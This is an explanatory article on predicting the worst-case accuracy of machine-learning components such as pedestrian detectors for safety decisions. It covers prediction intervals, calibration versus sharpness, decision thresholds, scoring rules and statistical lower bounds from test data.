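# Predicting the worst-case performance of machine-learning components for safety decisions

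## What a worst-case prediction states and who uses it

A machine-learning component is a trained model that does one job inside a larger system, such as detecting pedestrians for a car's brakes, estimating a patient's risk for a doctor, or answering questions in a help service. It learns its behaviour from examples, so people can't work out how often it will be wrong by reading a set of written rules. Before they rely on it where a mistake could injure someone, they need a performance forecast, which is a prediction of its accuracy in a given use, made before the outcomes are known. A worst-case prediction is a cautious forecast that gives the lowest accuracy the people responsible must plan for, over a stated range of conditions and at a stated level of confidence.

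### A pedestrian detector and its error rates

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents a small example in unusual detail. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that a Swedish research project built in a driving simulator. The project also produced a full safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A radar tracks objects ahead and computes how soon the car would hit them. When that time falls below four seconds, the system passes the camera image to a neural network trained to find pedestrians. If the network finds one, a second model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check that the detection is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes these checks.

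The network draws a rectangle around whatever it identifies as a pedestrian. Testers count a detection as correct if the overlap between this rectangle and the true one is at least half of the total area the two cover. Recall is the share of pedestrians that the component detects, and the miss rate is the share it misses. In SMIRK's final test, the network detected the pedestrian in 198,457 of the 202,712 images that contained one, a recall of 97.9% and a miss rate of 2.1%.

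Strictly, accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. This measure works well for a component that sorts X-rays into healthy and ill, but poorly for a pedestrian detector, because an image has no countable set of places where a pedestrian is correctly absent. SMIRK's developers therefore required the network to identify 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres and set a separate limit of one false alarm per thousand images. In practice, people often use "accuracy" to mean whichever of these measures the requirement uses.

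A failure rate is how often the component breaks its safety requirement, and it needs a unit, such as per image, per encounter or per hour. One missed image rarely matters when the camera delivers ten a second, so one SMIRK requirement is that 99% of runs of five consecutive images contain at most one miss. A component's failure rate is not the same as the rate of harm. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, the system braked at the first possible moment every time, but the car still hit two of them, one of whom had started 20 metres away and run towards it. Some of the network's "false alarms" were distant children around whom it had drawn badly fitting rectangles, and braking for them would have been right.

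### Four worst cases

People use "worst case" for at least four quantities, and a sound forecast of one can be badly wrong about another.

One kind of worst-case prediction gives the pessimistic end of the uncertainty about an average. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight published pedestrian detectors on street images in which they had labelled people by age, gender and skin tone. One detector, Faster R-CNN, missed 26% of the 591 children. A different 591 children would have given a somewhat different figure. If each child counts as an independent draw, a simple calculation puts the long-run miss rate below about 29% with 95% confidence. The same detector missed 5.2% of the 19,524 adults, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of 5.5%. More labelled images of the same kind would narrow the gap between each measured rate and its upper limit.

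More images would not reduce the difference in detection between children and adults, which concerns the worst situation or group. Li and colleagues found that the eight detectors missed, on average, 44% of children and 24% of adults, rising to 63% and 38% at night. Children made up only 3% of the labelled pedestrians, so they barely affect the overall average. SMIRK shows the same pattern, where recall was 84% for pedestrians partly outside the camera's view, who appeared in about one image in 200. Which group appears worst also depends on which characteristics were labelled. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) examined posture in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* and found detectors biased against pedestrians with parallel legs, with straight elbows, or seen from the side. The detectors they tested included three variants of YOLOv12, a much newer general-purpose detector than those in the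 earlier comparison.

Testers cannot measure a component on the worst plausible future data, because nobody has those data yet. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which testers measured a component and the data it meets in use. The simplest kind is a change in the mix of conditions. Li and colleagues give miss rates for adults of 19% by day and 38% by night. At those rates, a fleet that meets a tenth of its pedestrians at night would miss about 21% of them overall. If that share rises to six tenths in winter, the fleet would miss about 30% with the same detector. This calculation is possible only because the miss rate at night was measured. The same datasets held too little snow and fog to analyse, so a worst case for snow has to assume a limit on how much the new images differ from the old.

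The last meaning is the single worst event among very many uses. Suppose a detector fails for an entire encounter once in a million encounters. Hardly any driver would see this happen, but a fleet with ten million encounters a year should expect ten such failures annually. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 63% when p is one in a million and n is a million. An average success rate of 99.9999% does not measure how severe those few failures are. Similarly, when a language model answers hundreds of millions of questions, one answer with usable instructions for a weapon may matter more than everything the average measures. A test set of ordinary size will probably contain no such event.

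### Intervals for accuracy and intervals for outputs

Forecasters put a range around a single figure to show how far off it may be. A prediction interval is a range stated to contain the accuracy later observed, with a given probability. For example, a forecaster might give a 90% probability that a detector will find between 94% and 98% of next month's pedestrians. This interval is four percentage points wide; statisticians call narrow intervals sharp. Cautious decision-makers use only the bottom end. If the remaining 10% of probability is split evenly above and below the interval, 94% is a lower bound at 95% confidence.

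A method's coverage is the share of its intervals, over many forecasts, that contain the value that later occurs. The intervals are calibrated when their actual coverage matches their stated coverage. Of 200 forecasts at the 90% level, about 180 should contain the outcome. If only 140 do, the method's coverage is 70% and its users have been taking more risk than they knew. High coverage alone is easy to achieve, because an interval from 0 to 100% always contains the outcome.

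A confidence interval estimates the long-run rate, while a prediction interval gives a range for the count in one particular batch, so it must also allow for chance variation in that batch. For example, a detector with a long-run recall of exactly 97% will find between 94 and 100 pedestrians in most batches of 100.

Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*, built intervals of this sort for classifiers applied to a batch of unlabelled data. Much of the machine-learning literature, however, uses "prediction interval" to describe a single output. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report on learned components in physical systems, defines it for a classifier as a set of labels guaranteed to contain the true label with a specified probability. For a numerical answer, it is a range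 of numbers.

| | Interval for accuracy | Interval for an output |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The detector will find 94–98% of next month's pedestrians | This pedestrian is 31–33 metres ahead |
| What can refute it | A count over a whole labelled batch | The true position of this one pedestrian |
| When it is useful | Before release and at reviews | While the car is driving |
| Who or what uses it | People deciding about the component | The planning and braking software |

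Good intervals of one kind do not imply good intervals of the other. A classifier that answers every photograph with a set of ten labels could meet a 99% guarantee even if its best single guess was right half the time. Detectors have a worse problem, because a pedestrian the network misses gets no rectangle and therefore no output interval, however carefully the developers calibrated the rest. Predictions about single items can legitimately be combined into a prediction about a batch. The forecasting methods that Elder and colleagues study score each item for how likely the classifier is to have got it right, then average the scores into an expected accuracy for the batch. But that average is a single figure, and its possible error has to be estimated separately.

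### The conditions a forecast covers

A worst case is always the worst over some range of circumstances. Engineers call the range for which they approve a component its operating conditions or, in standards, its operational design domain. SMIRK's is deliberately narrow. It covers single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The choice of limits can determine whether a component passes. With the check for unfamiliar images switched on, SMIRK's recall for children was 99.4% within 80 metres and 76% beyond that. The developers set the limit at 80 metres, so the 76% figure falls outside the claim.

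Inside the boundary, a forecast still depends on how often each circumstance arises. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) formalizes this with two failure rates. The rate estimated from a test is the number of failures divided by the number of samples, so every sample counts equally. The rate in operation weights each input by the probability of meeting it. The two agree if the sample mirrors actual use, but for something like city traffic, nobody knows the true probabilities well enough to be sure it does. The paper calls the unknown difference an "assurance gap" and argues that closing it takes qualitative argument as well as statistics.

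Test data can also fail to reveal a weakness. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues masked the lower half of detected pedestrians in street images and observed the parts of a network that respond mainly to legs. Those parts were active for 80–85% of the unmasked images and at most 25% of the masked ones. Counting hits and misses on partly hidden pedestrians would not have revealed this dependence on the lower body. Burton and colleagues add that a test set probably shares the biases of the training set, and may represent ordinary traffic accurately but contain none of the rare critical cases.

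### Where the forecast enters a safety assessment

Functional safety assessment is the established way for engineers to look for how a system can fail and show that its safeguards are sufficient. In the National Academies committee's sequence, analysts identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and devise mitigations. They then write safety requirements, and designers build the system to meet them. Testers verify that the system meets the requirements and validate that it serves its safety purpose. The system is then maintained and monitored in service, and documented and certified as its domain requires.

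The analysis for SMIRK identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking when nothing is there. Either can kill, but the driver can still brake after a miss and can do almost nothing about false braking. The numerical limits on misses and false alarms are based on these hazards. Each limit also depends on a tolerable risk, the level of risk that society accepts in a given context. The National Academies committee holds that setting this level takes a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public. A worst-case prediction provides the figure that verifiers compare with the limit and that is later compared with events during monitoring, but it does not determine how much risk is tolerable.

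Machine learning makes this procedure harder in several ways. Engineers can test conventional software against a written specification, but for a learned component they have a collection of examples, which can never include every possible input. Mathematical proof does not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing to verify them. Training usually minimises average error, which tends to make a component more accurate on common cases but less accurate on rare ones. A component in a car or a hospital will also encounter situations that nobody foresaw, even within its operating conditions. Engineers can test how well it recognises unfamiliar situations by holding some known ones back from training, but the National Academies committee points out that nobody can check before deployment whether these resemble the unfamiliar situations it will encounter in use.

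The committee's best-known comparison is between the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier and a common safety baseline, an error rate of 10⁻⁹. The National Academies summary gives no unit for the baseline, which matters because at ten images a second, one error per billion images is about one in 28,000 hours of driving, far more frequent than one per billion hours. The classifier falls far short on either reading, so the committee is still right that the surrounding system has to make up for what the component cannot deliver. The committee also proposes dividing the component's operating conditions into scenarios, setting stricter error targets where the harm would be worse, and measuring accuracy and calibration in each scenario. This is a worst-situation approach, but the calibration still depends on an assumed mix of cases in use.

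### The decisions and who takes them

The people responsible for a component can use the forecast to decide whether to release it, restrict its operating conditions, add a fallback, test it more, or withdraw it. More testing makes sense when the requirement falls within the forecast's interval and further data could narrow that interval.

SMIRK's network alone raised false alarms in 0.21% of images within 80 metres, twice the permitted rate, so its developers used a check for unfamiliar images as a fallback. The check cut false alarms to 0.015%, but it also rejected some real pedestrians, and misses within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972 out of roughly 152,000. The result still met every requirement. Whether the trade-off was a good one depends on how serious each kind of error is, which the accuracy figures do not measure.

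Developers usually make the first forecast and decide whether to put the component forward. An assessor, ideally someone with no stake in the answer, then examines the evidence. For SMIRK, engineers from a partner company who had taken no part in building the network led the final verification. In regulated fields, an authority decides whether the product may be sold or used, and on what conditions. The operator, such as a hospital or a vehicle fleet, decides whether to switch it on in a particular place and when to switch it off. Operators seldom hold the test data, but they know their own conditions. The National Academies committee gives the example of an imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed at one where most patients are veterans or come from rural areas. The developer's interval may have been well calibrated for the first hospital, but the staff of the second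 are best placed to notice that it doesn't apply to their patients.

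## How the width and calibration of an interval change the decision

An interval for a component's accuracy must be turned into a decision to accept or reject the component, and how cautious that decision should be depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A false acceptance means releasing a component that then falls short of its requirement, and a false rejection means rejecting one that would have met it.

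### From two costs to one threshold

Let A be the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false rejection, each measured against what the right decision would have cost. Let q be the forecast probability that the component falls short. Accepting it has an expected cost of qA, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − q)R. Accepting is the cheaper choice when qA < (1 − q)R, which rearranges to

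q < R / (A + R)

If a false acceptance is 99 times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold is 1 in 100. An assessor can apply the rule without calculating q by accepting the component if the 1% quantile of its accuracy forecast meets the requirement. This quantile is the value that the accuracy has a 1% chance of falling below, so it is a lower bound at 99% confidence.

Doctors have used the same calculation since the 1970s to decide whom to treat. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) repeats a published example for colorectal cancer, in which a missed cancer scores −100, a treated cancer −11, an unnecessary procedure −1 and a healthy person left alone 0. Treating someone who has the cancer gains 89 points and treating someone who doesn't loses 1, so treatment has the higher expected score once the risk of cancer exceeds 1 in 90, or about 1.1%.

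R is easy to underrate. If a car maker rejects an emergency brake that would have met its requirement, some drivers go without one, and R includes the harm to the people they hit. The rule is also crude because it uses the same value of A whether a detector that needed a recall of 0.90 ends up at 0.89 or at 0.60. If the harm grows with the size of the shortfall, the decision should use the whole lower part of the forecast, not just one quantile.

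### A detector with a forecast recall of 0.95

Suppose a pedestrian detector must reach a recall of 0.90, and the forecast for its recall in use is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 0.95. With A = 99R, the detector passes only if the 1% quantile of this forecast is at least 0.90. That quantile lies 2.326 standard deviations below the centre, so 0.95 − 2.326σ must be at least 0.90, and the standard deviation σ can be at most about 0.0215. The detector therefore passes if σ is 0.02 and fails if σ is 0.04, even though the best guess is 0.95 in both cases.

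People will disagree about the cost ratio, but the largest acceptable σ depends only weakly on it. The largest acceptable σ is 0.039 at A = 9R and 0.016 at A = 999R, so multiplying the ratio by more than a hundred reduces it by a factor of about 2.4.

Errors in the stated σ do more damage. If the forecaster states a σ of 0.02 when the true value is 0.04, the stated 1% quantile is 0.903 and the detector passes, but its real chance of falling short is about 10.6%, about ten times what the rule allows. If the forecaster states 0.04 when the true value is 0.02, the stated quantile is 0.857 and the detector fails, although its real chance of falling short is only about 0.6%.

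Stating half the true σ adds about 25 times as much expected loss here as stating double. In the overconfident case, accepting has an expected loss of 10.5R, whereas refusing would have had one of 0.9R, so the error adds about 9.6R. In the underconfident case, refusing has an expected loss of 0.99R, whereas accepting would have had one of 0.61R, so the error adds about 0.4R.

### Calibrated intervals that are no use

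Despite that asymmetry, a forecaster should consider an interval's width as well as its coverage. An interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true value, but its lower end is too low to meet any useful requirement.

Forecasts can be exactly calibrated even if they ignore everything specific about the case. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives the example of a predictor that outputs the overall frequency of each outcome whatever it observes. Suppose an assessor knows that 80 of every 100 detectors of some type meet their requirement, and gives each one a 20% chance of falling short. That figure is right on average, but the 1% rule rejects all 100, and the 80 false rejections cost 80R. A second assessor studies the test results and gives 60 of the detectors a 0.5% chance of falling short and the other 40 a chance of about 49%. These forecasts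 are also calibrated. The rule now accepts the 60, at an expected cost of about 30R, and rejects the 40, at a cost of about 20R. The better-informed forecasts save about 30R per hundred detectors.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, turned this into the principle that forecasts should be as sharp as possible subject to calibration. They illustrated it with imaginary weather forecasters. Each day's weather is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on a randomly drawn number that represents the state of the atmosphere. One forecaster knows that number and forecasts that distribution. Another knows only the climate and forecasts the same broader distribution every day. Both forecasters' 90% intervals contain the weather 90% of the time, but the first forecaster's are 3.3 units wide and the second's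 are 4.7.

A narrow interval counts in a forecast's favour only once its coverage is right, because a forecaster can make any interval narrow by leaving out doubts.

### Scoring a narrow interval against a wide one

To compare two forecasters on past cases, an assessor needs a single number that rewards narrow intervals and punishes misses. For an interval from l to u with stated coverage 1 − α, and an observed accuracy x, the interval score is

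(u − l) + (2/α) × max(0, l − x) + (2/α) × max(0, x − u)

A lower score is better. The first term is the width, and the others penalize the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each point of distance adds as much to the score as twenty points of width. If the recall turns out to be 0.96, a narrow interval of 0.94 to 0.98 scores 0.04 and a wide one of 0.88 to 1.00 scores 0.12. If the recall is 0.93, the narrow one scores 0.04 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.24 and the wide one still scores 0.12.

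A release decision uses only the lower bound, and for that the quantile loss fits better. It is also known as the pinball loss. For a bound b at level τ, such as τ = 0.01, the loss is

τ(x − b) if x ≥ b, and (1 − τ)(b − x) if x < b

At τ = 0.01, the quantile loss penalizes each point of accuracy below the bound 99 times as much as each point above it, the same ratio as A to R in the example. The interval score is the sum of the quantile losses for the two ends, multiplied by 2/α. It therefore also penalizes a forecaster when a component does better than the upper end, even though that is not a problem for any safety decision.

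The table applies both scores to the detector above. Each figure is the long-run average over many such detectors.

| Stated σ | True σ | Decision | Coverage of the 90% interval | Interval score | Quantile loss at 1%, × 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | accept | 90% | 0.083 | 0.53 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | refuse | 99.9% | 0.132 | 0.93 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | accept | 59% | 0.251 | 2.88 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | refuse | 90% | 0.165 | 1.07 |

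Whichever value is true, the forecaster who states it gets the lower score. Statisticians call such a score proper, meaning that forecasters cannot expect to improve it by stating something other than what they believe. The honest narrow forecast also scores better than the honest wide one, so forecasters can improve their scores by learning more about the component.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Being proper is therefore not enough reason to choose a score. A forecaster with excellent lower bounds and careless upper ones may rank below another on the interval score but above it on the quantile loss for the lower bound. The quantile-loss ranking is the relevant one for a release decision.

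### How average calibration can mislead

Because coverage is an average, errors in opposite directions can cancel. Gneiting and colleagues give a weather example, borrowed from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a forecaster assigns each day's forecast to one of three students at random. The first student's forecasts are always half a unit too high and the second's half a unit too low, while the third's are centred correctly but too wide. Over 10,000 days the combined record looks almost perfect, although no forecast was right. For example, the weather falls below the stated 5% quantile on 12.6% of the first student's days and on about 1.6% of each of the others', which averages to 5.3%.

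An acceptance rule makes this worse because it selects the forecasts that look best. Suppose the forecasts for a company's detectors are all correctly centred on 0.95, with a true σ of 0.025. Each detector then has a 2.3% chance of missing the requirement of 0.90, and the rule should reject them all. The stated σ is 0.020 for half of the detectors and 0.035 for the rest. The forecasting method's 90% intervals contain the outcome 81% of the time in the first half and 98% in the second. An auditor would probably approve the method because its overall coverage is 89.5%. But the rule accepts only the half with overconfident forecasts, where the stated risk is 0.6% and the real risk is nearly four times as high.

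Average width can be gamed in a similar way. Suppose a detector's recall is predictable to within a standard deviation of 1 point in nine months out of ten, and of 10 points in the tenth month, when it snows. Intervals with 90% coverage in every month are 6.3 points wide on average. A forecaster who instead gives six-point intervals in the easy months and a single value in the snowy month, which is certain to miss, still gets coverage of about 90%, with an average width of only 5.4 points. This forecaster's interval score is much worse, at 21 against 8. Anyone who checked only average coverage and average width would still choose this forecaster, whose misses nearly all occur in snowy months.

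A forecast can be wrong in the tail even when it is about right in the middle. Recall can't exceed 1, so a normal distribution is only an approximation. A beta distribution is a more natural choice because it stays between 0 and 1, and it has a longer tail on the low side when its mean is near 1. With a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the beta distribution puts about 1.8% of the probability below 0.90, compared with 0.6% for the normal distribution. If the beta distribution is the true one, the normal forecast's 90% interval covers about 92% of outcomes, so it looks slightly cautious. But the detector fails the 1% rule, which it would pass under the normal forecast.

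Summary measures of calibration also don't show whether an error changes the decision. The most common one, the expected calibration error, averages the gap between stated and observed probabilities. A forecast of 40% that should have been 60% contributes a gap of 20 percentage points but doesn't change the decision, since the component fails the 1% rule either way. A forecast of 0.5% that should have been 2.5% contributes only 2 points but reverses the decision. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) proposes instead to measure miscalibration by how much payoff someone loses by trusting the forecast.

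### Calibration conditional on the forecast

The remedy is to check coverage separately within groups of similar forecasts. At the company above, an auditor who looked only at the accepted detectors would have found coverage of 81% and stopped the releases.

*Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, by Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, works out how much calibration a yes-or-no decision needs. Its leading example is a hospital that books a new patient if a current one will probably leave within a few days. A forecaster is threshold calibrated if, for every cutoff the user might choose, its probabilities are right on average both among the cases the rule accepts and among those it refuses. The paper proves that the loss the forecasts predict equals the loss the user will suffer, however much loss each kind of error causes, if and only if the forecaster is threshold calibrated, so average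 calibration is not enough.

To achieve it, their algorithm finds the cutoff where the forecasts are most wrong, splits the cases there, corrects each side separately, and repeats until the largest error is small. They tested it with simulated users who had different cutoffs and costs. On hospital stays and on a standard protein dataset, it narrowed the gap between predicted and actual loss more than any rival method. Correcting only the average didn't reliably help, and on the protein data it widened the gap at some cutoffs. The decisions were about as good as before, but users had a more accurate estimate of their losses before deciding, which is most of what an assessor wants from a performance forecast.

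Calibration to the decision also justifies taking a forecast at face value. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) considers a user who knows only that the forecasts are right on average within each group of cases that leads to the same action. The best worst-case policy for that user is to act on the forecast as stated, and adding a safety margin gains nothing. Assessors can therefore use forecasts without an added margin if they are right on average among accepted components and, separately, among refused ones.

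A finer version groups cases by the predicted value itself. van der Laan and Alaa (2024), in *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction*, ask for two things together:

- Among all cases with the same point prediction, the average outcome equals that prediction.
- Among all cases with the same point prediction, the interval contains the outcome at least as often as stated.

The first condition rules out intervals that are wide only because their centres are inaccurate. The second prevents low coverage on confident predictions from being hidden in the average by high coverage on unconfident ones.

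The method needs a trained model and a set of labelled cases that the model was not trained on. It first fits a step function to those cases, which never decreases and replaces each raw prediction with the average outcome on its step. It then measures how far the outcomes on each step lie from that average, and takes the distance that covers, say, 90% of them as the half-width of the interval. The new case belongs in this calculation too, but its outcome is unknown. The method therefore tries every possible value, refits the step function each time, and keeps the values that lie within the resulting half-width of their step's average.

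The resulting coverage holds for any model and any number of labelled cases, provided that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. However, the perfectly calibrated prediction depends on the unseen outcome, so the method can only give a range that contains it. This range shrinks quickly as the labelled set grows.

Van der Laan and Alaa tried this on survey records of 15,656 Americans, predicting how much medical care each would use. In one version they deliberately used a model that predicted too high. The self-calibrating method corrected this bias and gave the narrowest intervals, while methods that left the predictions alone had to widen theirs to compensate. Kuleshov and Deshpande (2022), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, show a related gain on a time series where half the points fell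 outside a neural network's 90% intervals. A correction that depended on the forecast stretched only the intervals that were already wide, and reached the same coverage with less width overall than a correction for average coverage, which stretched every interval.

These methods predict single outcomes, such as one patient's use of care. To apply them to a component's accuracy, a forecaster would treat each past deployment as one case, with a predicted and an observed accuracy, and would need many comparable deployments. As van der Laan and Alaa point out, no method can guarantee coverage in every possible circumstance without assumptions about the data, so someone still has to choose the groups. Conditionally calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. For example, the assessor who gave every detector a 20% risk also passes the test of Sahoo and colleagues.

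### Whether a safety decision should ignore width

A cautious engineer may think that, because lives are at stake, the assessor should compare the conservative lower bound with the requirement and ignore the interval's width.

There is good support for one part of this view, that an interval which has to be wrong is better too wide than too narrow. Simeone proves that someone who wants the best result they can guarantee with a given probability loses nothing by working from a set of possibilities and planning for the worst one in it. The guarantee holds for any set with the stated coverage, so it's safe to use a set that is larger than necessary. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that for planning it is much better to be calibrated than sharp, since an overconfident model can fail to predict a collision. They had a program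 choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards, with and without a correction to its stated uncertainty. The correction raised its total reward on all four real datasets, on one of them from 208 to 604 out of a possible 1,200, and made no real difference on two artificial ones that fitted the program's assumptions. The 25-to-1 ratio in the detector example also favors an interval that is too wide.

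The lower bound depends on the interval's width. In the detector example it is 0.95 − 2.326σ. "Conservative" also has no meaning until someone picks a confidence level. With σ = 0.02, the detector's lower bound is 0.917 at 95% confidence, 0.903 at 99% and 0.888 at 99.9%. The last of these fails the requirement, as would the most conservative possible bound, zero. Simeone's proof has the same gap, because the guarantee for an oversized set may be too weak to permit any action except refusal. The consequences of the two errors are a better guide to choosing the confidence level than a habit of rounding down.

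A better argument for extra caution is that the forecast may be miscalibrated. Rothblum and Yona worked out how far this should move the threshold, t = R/(A + R). If the real risk is q, the wrong decision wastes an amount proportional to the distance between q and t. If the stated risk s may be off by up to e in either direction, accepting risks a waste proportional to s + e − t. Refusing risks a waste proportional to t − (s − e), or to t if s is smaller than e, because a real risk can't be negative. The cautious user accepts only while the first amount is smaller.

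If t is at least e (and not close to 1), the two amounts balance at s = t, so the threshold doesn't change. If t is smaller than e, they balance at s = 2t − e. For t = 1%, a possible error of 1 percentage point leaves the threshold at 1%, an error of 1.5 points lowers it to 0.5%, and an error of 2 points lowers it to zero, so the user refuses every component. A threshold of 1% is therefore workable only if the forecaster's stated risks are accurate to within one or two percentage points, which is demanding.

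Rothblum and Yona then tried cautious thresholds on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries, of whom 23% died within six months. Caution helped when they had trained the prediction model on few patients. It also helped for patients who had been short of oxygen, for whom the model was poorly calibrated. At some thresholds, using the model on that group did more harm than using no model, and the cautious version removed nearly all of this harm. But with plenty of training data, allowing for a large error when the actual error was small gave up much of the model's benefit. So did a threshold based on the single worst calibration error, which usually came from a range of predictions with few patients. The right amount of caution therefore depends on how much miscalibration to expect.

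Over many decisions, unnecessarily wide intervals cause large losses. If a forecaster always states σ = 0.04 for detectors whose true σ is 0.02, the rule refuses them all, although about 994 of every thousand would have met the requirement. At A = 99R, refusing a thousand such detectors leads to a loss of 994R, while accepting them all would have led to a loss of about 615R, from the six that fell short.

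When a bound is too cautious, a manager who has seen refused components repeatedly perform well elsewhere will press for an exception, and will usually be right. After a few exceptions, the working rule is someone's judgement about which refusals to take seriously. That rule has no stated coverage, and the bound no longer stops the component that should be refused. It is hard to say how often this happens in safety work, because organisations rarely publish their overrides. A forecaster can at least avoid encouraging it by keeping the interval calibrated and putting the caution in A, where everyone can see how much there is and argue about it.

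## Lower bounds from labelled test data

A count of a component's errors on labelled examples is the most direct evidence for forecasting its performance. If testers draw the examples at random from the intended use, they can use the count to calculate a lower bound on the component's accuracy without knowing how it works.

### The exact binomial bound

Suppose a pedestrian detector with an unknown long-run recall p finds k of the n pedestrians in a test. If each pedestrian is an independent draw, k follows a binomial distribution. The exact lower bound at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value of p at which a result of k or better has a probability of 5%:

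Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = k to i = n

A detector with a true recall below the lower bound would do at least as well as the observed result in fewer than one test in twenty. Over many tests, the bound exceeds the true recall at most 5% of the time, whatever the true recall is.

At 95% confidence, a detector that finds 95 of 100 pedestrians has a lower bound on recall of about 0.898, and one that finds 950 of 1,000 has a bound of about 0.937. Measured recall is 0.95 in both cases, but only the larger test supports a requirement of 0.90. At 99% confidence, the bounds drop to 0.874 and 0.932. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) calls this calculation the test set bound and urges researchers to report their results with it.

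Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound. For a measured accuracy p̂ and a permitted error probability δ, it is

p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's bound is 0.828 for the smaller test and 0.911 for the larger one. It is looser because it holds for any score between 0 and 1, so it allows for the largest possible variance, 0.25. Right-or-wrong answers have that variance only when the component is right half the time. At 95% accuracy, their variance is 0.0475. Hoeffding's bound is still useful for graded scores, such as the overlap between a detector's rectangle and the true one, which don't follow a binomial distribution.

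### Tests without a failure

If the component passes every test, the exact bound becomes very simple. A component with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p this is close to 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Tests needed, all passed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
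| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

Hoeffding's bound would need about 15,000 passes for the first row.

A test plan that allows one failure needs 473 tests to rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, and one that allows two needs 628. Testers have to choose the plan beforehand. If they start with 299 tests and add more whenever a failure occurs, a bad component gets several chances to pass and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

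The rule also rejects many good components. A component that fails in 0.5% of cases, half the permitted rate, passes all 299 tests only 22% of the time. Even with a failure rate of 0.1%, it is rejected about one time in four. For a reasonable chance of passing, a developer therefore needs either a component far better than the requirement or a larger test that allows some failures.

### Why testing can't show ultra-high reliability

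Civil aviation often requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that with a system that only just met this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But by the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement takes three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine.

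The same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined the ways around this. They took a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

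Another approach is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Their one exception is a system that acts rarely but can be tested quickly, which excludes a component that reads a camera ten times a second. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years.

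Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an assessor should believe. An assessor who starts out almost completely ignorant and sees t₀ hours without a failure should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to the system surviving another t hours. An even chance of surviving another billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without a failure. An assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours, and wants even odds that the system survives a million, essentially has to believe before testing that it will last that long.

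They found that other kinds of evidence help less than people hope. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its earlier uses, an assessor with no prior view should give the next use a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. Ten successes out of ten therefore still leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next use fails. Redundancy also helps less than people hope, because in experiments separately written programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two versions that each fail once in 10,000 inputs would fail together only once in 100 million if their failures were independent. Two detectors trained on similar street images would probably also tend to fail on the same inputs.

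In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complained that people had credited their earlier work with setting a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had set none, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can collect. Testing can easily check many requirements for learned components, including the 93% recall that SMIRK's developers asked for. It is much harder to collect enough evidence when a safety case relies on a component failing less than, say, once in ten million encounters.

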